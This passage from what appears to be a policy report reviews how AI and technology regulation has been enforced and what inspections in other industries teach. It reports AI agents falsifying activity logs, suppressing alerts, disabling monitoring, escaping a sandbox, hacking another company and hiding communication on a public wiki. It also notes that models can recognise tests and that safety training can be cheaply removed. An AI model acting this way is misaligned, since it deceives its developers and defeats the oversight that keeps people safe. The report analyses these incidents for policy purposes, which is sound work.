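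In July 2019, after an FTC investigation of more than a year, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for deceiving users about their control over their own data. The FTC called the amount a record. It was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and Facebook announced strong quarterly earnings on the same day as the settlement (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2019). In its majority statement, the FTC (2019) said that Facebook had let financial considerations affect how it enforced its rules on outside apps. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented because the settlement did little about what Facebook had gained from its data practices.

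The settlement also created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and required chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally, according to the FTC's fact sheet. But in May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with this second order too, an accusation Meta disputed.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for breaking an order. Although the first order, in 2012, was weak, there would probably have been no $5 billion penalty in 2019 without it.

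### European privacy law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for misusing personal data. The largest fine in the law's first seven years was €1.2 billion, which Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in May 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained about those transfers in 2013. The regulator also ordered Meta to stop the transfers, but less than two months later the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a new arrangement with the United States that let them continue.

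Fines are also much harder to collect than to impose. Ireland's regulator handles many of the biggest cases because Meta, Google and TikTok have their European headquarters in Dublin. By early 2026, it had reportedly collected about €20 million of the roughly €4 billion in fines it had imposed since 2020, or 0.5%. In Ireland, a company does not have to pay until its appeals are over and a court has confirmed the fine.

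The GDPR changed what companies do, though some of the change was brief. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology firms they used by about 15% in the week after the law took effect, but the number had returned to its old level by the end of 2018. But Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years after the law took effect, European firms were storing 26% less data than comparable American firms. Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined pop-ups asking British web users for consent to tracking and found that only about 12% met minimal legal requirements.

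At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for users to opt out of having their data used for training. The regulator was concerned about personal data and children, not the model's capabilities, but the case shows that a regulator can get a model withdrawn quickly when the developer wants to keep its customers in that country.

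### European competition and platform law

Europe's largest fines on technology companies come from competition law, where appeals can take longer than the investigation. Two newer laws regulate platforms more directly. The Digital Markets Act sets rules for the biggest platforms in advance, so the European Commission does not have to prove harm to competition each time. The Digital Services Act covers illegal content and transparency.

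| Company and subject | Case opened | Decision | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, shopping results | 2010 | 2017 | €2.42 billion | The EU's top court upheld it in 2024 |
| Google, Android phones | 2015 | 2018 | €4.34 billion | A court cut it to €4.13 billion in 2022 |
| Qualcomm, payments to Apple | 2015 | 2018 | €997 million | A court annulled it in 2022 |
| Google, search advertising | 2016 | 2019 | €1.49 billion | A court annulled it in 2024 |
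| Apple, App Store rules (Digital Markets Act) | March 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million | Apple changed its terms and appealed |
| X, transparency (Digital Services Act) | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million | X challenged it in court |

Enforcement is faster under the newer laws, but even the 13 months the Apple case took would be long for a frontier model, which its developer may replace within months. The Commission can act much sooner by threatening an interim ban. In April 2024, it threatened to suspend a TikTok app feature that paid people to watch videos, because it feared the feature was addictive. TikTok suspended the feature in the EU two days later and promised in August never to bring it back. The feature was a minor part of TikTok's business, and an AI developer would probably fight harder to keep its best model available.

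### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to choose whom to hire or promote have needed an independent auditor to test it each year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants, but the law does not require the software to pass the test.

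For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers that autumn for posted audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. They found audits from only 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers only software that replaces human judgement or outweighs other factors, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, 18 audits would mean that 90% complied, but if 300 did, only 6% complied. Nobody outside the company can tell which case is true, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied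 said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. Auditors compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.6, and American regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Publishing a bad result gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while the maximum fine for publishing nothing is $1,500 a day.

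At least one employer changed its behaviour, telling the researchers that it had chosen not to use such software for jobs in the city. But there are too few audits to show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

New York City did not look hard for breaches of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. The city had also received only two complaints in two years, partly because its telephone service sent many callers to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city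 has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

Laws on frontier models avoid part of this problem because only a few companies train such models and regulators know who they are. But those companies are still the first to judge whether they must report an incident.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, including a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

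These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce risks and restrict or recall a model in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission can also impose such fines for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. Before ordering a recall, the Commission normally holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

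The EU has postponed other parts of the act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. National governments are also late. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission their contact for market surveillance, which was due the previous August (dates from 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Neither delay affects the rules for frontier models, which the Commission enforces itself through its AI Office.

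The EU's AI Office is small for its job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On August 24, the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

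More than 30 providers received requests, so the evaluation unit has roughly one person for each. Cornelißen says most requests went to companies not already talking to the office informally. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

The Hugging Face incident became public 12 days before the enforcement powers began. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In the next case, OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, which would show whether OpenAI had met the act's deadline. The company's leaders had reportedly known of the problem for weeks.

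On September 11, the same spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But as of early December, there is no public record of the Commission fining a provider under these rules or restricting a frontier model. Four months is too short to call that a failure, given how long earlier European cases took.

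### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It is the successor to a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto it, calling the dangers "hypothetical".

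SB 53 instead requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must follow that plan, publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to the California Legislature's text, the law protects employees who report a serious danger in good faith. However, it sets no standard that a plan must meet. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million in an earlier version to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker terms to lobbying by the technology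 industry.

The first public allegation of a breach came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own published plan required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the plan's wording was ambiguous. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, Fortune (2026) reported.

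The Hugging Face incident was a much bigger test of SB 53, but the law did not apply. At a hearing on August 10, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers only four kinds of incident, two of which require death or injury, while a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but it counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, so the incident arguably belonged in this fourth category. In July, the day before it announced the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to the public broadcaster KQED, that incident also fell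 outside the law.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, which sounds much closer to the fourth kind of incident. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. Only the governor and legislature receive them, and those copies may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The state is due to publish its first anonymous summary in January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

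California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began building an AI accountability programme in the winter, when he ordered xAI to stop its chatbot from producing sexual images of people without their consent, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In August he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and on September 29 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

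Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the suit accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

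These older legal tools could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. No court has ruled on the suit yet, and there is no public record of a fine under SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, the act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version legislators first passed.

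The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has filed a report under it and the state has had nothing to enforce. The new office could make the act stronger than SB 53 in practice, because its staff will work mainly on overseeing frontier developers. That depends on how many experts the state hires and how much they can find out beyond what developers choose to report.

### Documents, changed practices and stopped models

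The enforcement record is strongest on getting companies to publish documents and weakest on stopping AI models. A company can publish what a law requires without changing its practices, or change its practices and still keep a dangerous product.

| Law | Documents published | Practices changed | Products or models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook orders | Some outside assessments | New board committee and executive duties | None known |
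| GDPR | Privacy notices on most websites | Less data stored; fewer outside firms on websites, briefly | ChatGPT in Italy, for four weeks |
| Platform laws | Regular reports on risks and content removal | Apple's App Store terms | One TikTok feature |
| New York City hiring law | 18 audits from 391 employers | One employer avoided the software | None known |
| EU AI Act, frontier models | Documentation and at least one incident report | Too early to measure | None |
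| SB 53 | Safety plans and model reports | No measured effect | None |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

Even the published plans can't all be credited to SB 53, because the leading developers had voluntarily published similar ones before the law existed. OpenAI paused training and added monitors in 2026 after its agents had broken into another company, but no regulator had ordered it to. A fair test of these laws would compare developers they cover with similar ones they don't, as economists did with the GDPR. That comparison is hard to make because nearly every frontier developer wants to sell in California and Europe.

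Regulators have stopped ordinary products, however, so the lack of AI cases does not show that stopping a frontier model is impossible. In both European examples in the table, the company gave way within days because the regulator could name the product, had the power to block it and did not have to finish its investigation first. The Commission now has similar powers over frontier models, but they would be much harder to use against a model that a developer in California runs only for its own staff.

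### Is disclosure a useful first step?

Anthropic first supported disclosure laws hoping that the evidence would help lawmakers write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes the same case for SB 53, calling it a "critical first step". The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. AEI also considers required transparency the right place to start when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

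A second argument for disclosure is that it makes enforcement easier. A prosecutor can compare a company's published promises with what it did, as the FTC did with Facebook and Bonta is now doing with OpenAI. A developer that publishes nothing is harder to accuse of deception. SB 53 also makes it an offence for a developer to break its published safety plan, which may not be true of a purely voluntary plan.

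The weakness of SB 53 is that companies write their own promises. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project says the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer that promises less is therefore less likely to break the law, and a fine for breaking a careful plan could lead its rivals to publish vague ones. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group ARI, adds that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

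The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports ARI's complaint. Outside researchers could examine the incident only with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. According to Mission Local, they studied activity from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to judge how well the company had responded. An auditor with legal powers would not have needed to accept those limits.

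State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress when he said so, and a yearly audit could easily have missed a message board that agents began using in May. But SB 1047 would have given the state a routine way to check what developers told it, which SB 53 lacks. Fewer developers now criticize Wiener. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

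Both sides can be right, because a weak law may be worth having if a stronger one follows. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to make sure it hears about serious incidents, build up independent testing and prepare for recursive self-improvement. But stronger rules might come too late. The FTC issued its second Facebook order seven years after its first, and only after a scandal, though Facebook's users could recover from the breach in between. If a failure of control over a superintelligence were permanent, legislators would have to strengthen the law before such a failure showed that it was too weak.

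## Inspections and audits in other industries

Older industries offer better evidence on whether checking a company makes it safer. Factories, banks and nuclear plants have had inspectors for decades, and a few regulators have chosen some of their targets at random. Inspectors normally go where there are already problems, so without random selection, comparing inspected companies with uninspected ones can make inspections seem to cause accidents.

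### Random safety inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% and injury costs fell 26% at the inspected firms relative to the others. The study found no sign of lost jobs or sales. The sample was small, so the true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%.

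In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine (2012) said the improvement lasted at least five years. He said he had counted insurance claims instead of using the firms' own safety logs because inspectors often make a firm keep better logs, so its recorded injuries can rise while the workplace gets safer. Counts of AI incidents can also rise because of better record-keeping, even while safety improves.

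Levine called the study a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. A review by the US Department of Labor rated its evidence only "moderate", because the researchers did not have the list the agency had drawn firms from and had to assemble the comparison group themselves.

The same team then studied a federal programme that did keep its lists. It covered 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, an inspection cut serious injuries by about 4% over four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a 9% reduction over five years. Part of the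 difference is probably because 24% of the workplaces not selected in the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, and the lower figure is not adjusted for this.

An inspection cost the federal agency about $3,400 and prevented between 0.8 and 2.4 serious injuries. That works out to roughly $1,400 to $4,250 per injury prevented, which is an excellent return. But few people would be satisfied with a regulator that prevented only 9% of AI catastrophes.

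### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. A plant could not keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

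Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
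- From the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats earned up to 50% more than those whose readings did not.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for one air pollutant, but engineers who repeated the readings found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

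Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the plants assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them. So the change came from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this, and the effect drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, who had reason to worry about an honest report because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

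The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

The auditors that American developers have promised to hire by December 31 will work under a system much like Gujarat's old one. A government could copy Gujarat's new system by having developers pay into a fund and letting a public agency assign the auditors. Few organisations can test a frontier model, however, so the agency might have only three or four to choose from by lottery. Repeating a fifth of the tests would also be harder, because two competent teams could test the same model for deception and honestly disagree, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers.

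### More inspections or better-aimed ones

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which the researchers doubled how often the regulator inspected a group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because inspectors already had a fair idea which plants polluted most. They visited half the plants less than once a year, and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The researchers estimate that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

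The American results are consistent with this. Random inspections in the United States reduced injuries, but Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing better where to inspect.

An AI regulator already knows which companies to visit but has difficulty deciding what to inspect inside them. A developer may have hundreds of experiments running and more agent logs than any team could read, so the regulator has to guess which of them matter. Gujarat's inspectors also had poor information about the plants, even though they could see the smoke.

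Letting officials choose whom to inspect is also risky, because they can use that discretion to harass a company they dislike. After the American government's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might reasonably prefer that some inspections be assigned by lottery.

### Supervisors who stay

Bank supervision is closer to having an embedded evaluator. Supervisors from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, often meet a bank's managers, read its internal reports and can demand changes, usually in confidence.

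*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) measures the effect of bank supervision by comparing banks that receive different amounts of it. The Federal Reserve's 12 districts have had the same borders since 1913, and supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks. A bank that ranks fourth in one district might rank only eleventh in another, where it would get about half as much of the supervisors' time. Using data from 1991 to 2014, the paper matches top-ranked banks with similar but lower-ranked banks in other districts.

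Bad loans were about 25% lower as a share of lending at the banks with more supervision, and earnings were about 40% less volatile. These differences were largest in downturns. The more supervised banks grew as fast as the others and made as much profit. The bad-loan result is only weakly statistically significant, and the banks may have differed in ways that the matching missed. The researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks.

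Two limits of this study matter a lot for AI. Bank failures were so rare in the sample that the study had to measure warning signs instead. It also left out the very largest banks because there were no similar banks to compare them with. Like those banks, frontier developers are few in number and have no close equivalents.

Closer supervision also does not guarantee that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen serious problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

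### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA delegates this work because Boeing's engineers know the company's aircraft best, but this means that Boeing pays people who check its aircraft.

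The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from only one of two sensors on the fuselage. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of the change. Boeing also got mentions of MCAS removed from the pilots' manual. It had a financial reason to play the system down because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

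On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted the software more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

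The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed Boeing's secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they said Boeing had captured. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the investigators also said FAA managers had undercut their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Boeing later admitted in a settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA.

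*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation Inspector General, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the agency had followed the established process. An AI developer could likewise submit every document a law requires, and its regulator could still miss a critical change.

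The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. A law passed in December 2020 made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in which of their employees may act on its behalf. Two months later the inspector general still had doubts about the FAA's oversight, and Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency was short of engineers. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA responded by capping Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month. The FAA could enforce this cap because aircraft are easy to count.

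### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen hid its diesel cars' excess emissions from American regulators by making the cars run cleaner during tests. The regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

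Outsiders found the discrepancy when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, when regulators threatened not to approve its cars for the following year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the affair cost the company more than $30 billion, several times Facebook's record privacy penalty.

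An AI model that has learned what tests look like could behave better in them even if no engineer intended it to. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. The remedy for cars was to measure them in ordinary use, and Transluce did something similar when it searched the open web for traces of OpenAI's agents. But the engineers in West Virginia could get a Volkswagen without asking the company, whereas outsiders need a developer's permission to get access to a model it keeps for its own staff.

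### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Most sites have at least two. Federal rules give inspectors the same access as regular employees and forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. This is very close to what Amodei wants for AI evaluators. The industry pays for most of the NRC's budget through fees, but a plant cannot choose its inspectors or dismiss them. Inspectors normally have to leave a site after seven years so that they don't grow too close to its staff.

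The NRC can also shut a plant down. In 1987, it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for two years. The tip came from an informant, even though inspectors were stationed at the plant.

Even this regime nearly failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001, the NRC was worried about cracks in reactors of this type and wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC agreed to wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure. The resident inspectors had known of some warning signs but had not understood them. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's finances had contributed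 heavily to the delay.

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. Inspectors deserve some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because there are no uninspected plants to compare them with.

### Why flying became so safe

Aviation has the strongest safety record of these industries, despite its faults over the 737 MAX. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimate that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

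Better engines and navigation explain part of this, and the way the industry learns from crashes explains another part. In the United States, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes, using recorders that survive the impact to find out what the aircraft and crew did. The agency does not regulate airlines, so it can blame the FAA as freely as it blames a pilot. By contrast, OpenAI set the terms on which outside researchers could study the Hugging Face incident.

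Aviation also has a system for reporting mistakes that did no harm. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes an FAA penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports. AI developers could set up a similar system for near misses, and their staff might use it more readily than a hotline to the attorney general.

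Airlines have a commercial interest in safety because people buy fewer tickets when they are afraid to fly. AI developers would probably suffer from a public disaster too, but they can gain from taking a risk that nobody sees, such as giving an internal AI agent more freedom in order to speed up research.

### The conditions for effective inspection

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
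|---|---|---|
| The firm does not choose its checker | Gujarat's new system; nuclear plants | Developers choose and pay their own auditors |
| Unannounced or constant access | Nuclear plants | Some voluntary evaluators; access on the developer's terms |
| Harm that someone can measure | Injuries, emissions, bad loans | No agreed measure of alignment or dangerous capability |
| Skilled staff | Nuclear plants; crash investigation | Small public teams competing with developers for the same people |
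| Many similar trials | Flights | Few models, each different from the last |
| Power to stop operation | Gujarat; nuclear plants; aviation | EU powers, so far unused; improvised orders in the United States |

Within a year or two, a law could provide independent auditors, access to AI developers and the power to stop their work. Expertise takes longer to build and mainly requires money. Nuclear inspectors do not need to be better physicists than the reactor's designers, because they can consult colleagues and follow established procedures, which AI regulators are still writing for their own field.

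Workplace inspectors succeed partly because a missing saw guard looks much the same in every factory, and because injuries such as a severed finger are easy to identify. No legislature can make the harm from AI equally easy to measure or supply a long series of similar trials. An inspector might judge a developer's monitoring to be sound even though it would miss the way the next model misbehaves.

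These conditions depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues point out that random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the work, and that a higher fee without repeat checks leaves room for bribes. Embedded evaluators likewise need someone with the power to act on their findings.

### Learning from accidents

The biggest difference is that these industries learned from accidents that society could survive and that happened often enough to study. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the risk per trial could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level, so more trials without an accident rule out smaller risks.

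The world's airlines make around 40 million flights a year, so nine months without a crash would show that the risk per flight was below one in 10 million. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown since Three Mile Island, which only rules out a risk above about one in 1,500 per reactor per year. If developers released 40 frontier models without a catastrophe, the risk from the 41st could still be 7%, even if it were no more dangerous than the first 40.

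Nuclear accidents are rare, so engineers estimate their likelihood by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. If a pump fails one time in 100 and its backup independently does the same, both fail together one time in 10,000. AI developers could make similar estimates for monitors and sandboxes, but multiplying the failure rates this way would understate the risk if a single cause could defeat both. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators. A superintelligence could look for one method that defeats both the monitor and the sandbox.

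Developers can also learn from small incidents before a large one happens, if the lesson reaches the people who need it. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the same plant that later nearly lost its reactor lid. The operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the mistake in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that the same error at full power could be far worse. Eighteen months after the incident, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there had not received the warning, and they turned the emergency cooling down. About half the core melted, but the containment building held.

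## Oversight across national borders

A government can compel only the people, companies and equipment within its reach. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, can close a reactor in Ohio but not one in France. Laws on AI have the same limit, which matters more for AI because people can use a model almost anywhere, regardless of where its developer trained it.

### Three ways around national rules

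A developer can train its models in a country with looser rules. Other countries can keep the product out of their markets, as Italy briefly did with ChatGPT, but they cannot stop a foreign company from building it. American developers would find it hard to move, though. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Developers who are already abroad, mainly in China, are a harder problem for an American regulator.

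Open-weight models cross borders even more easily, and users can remove their safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safeguards from one of Meta's models with a single chip and less than $200. The modified model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two tests.

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and American companies use them because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a November report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs consider the use of these models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work. But American restrictions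 can make Chinese models more attractive. After the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June, businesses abroad had good reason to prefer models it could not cut off.

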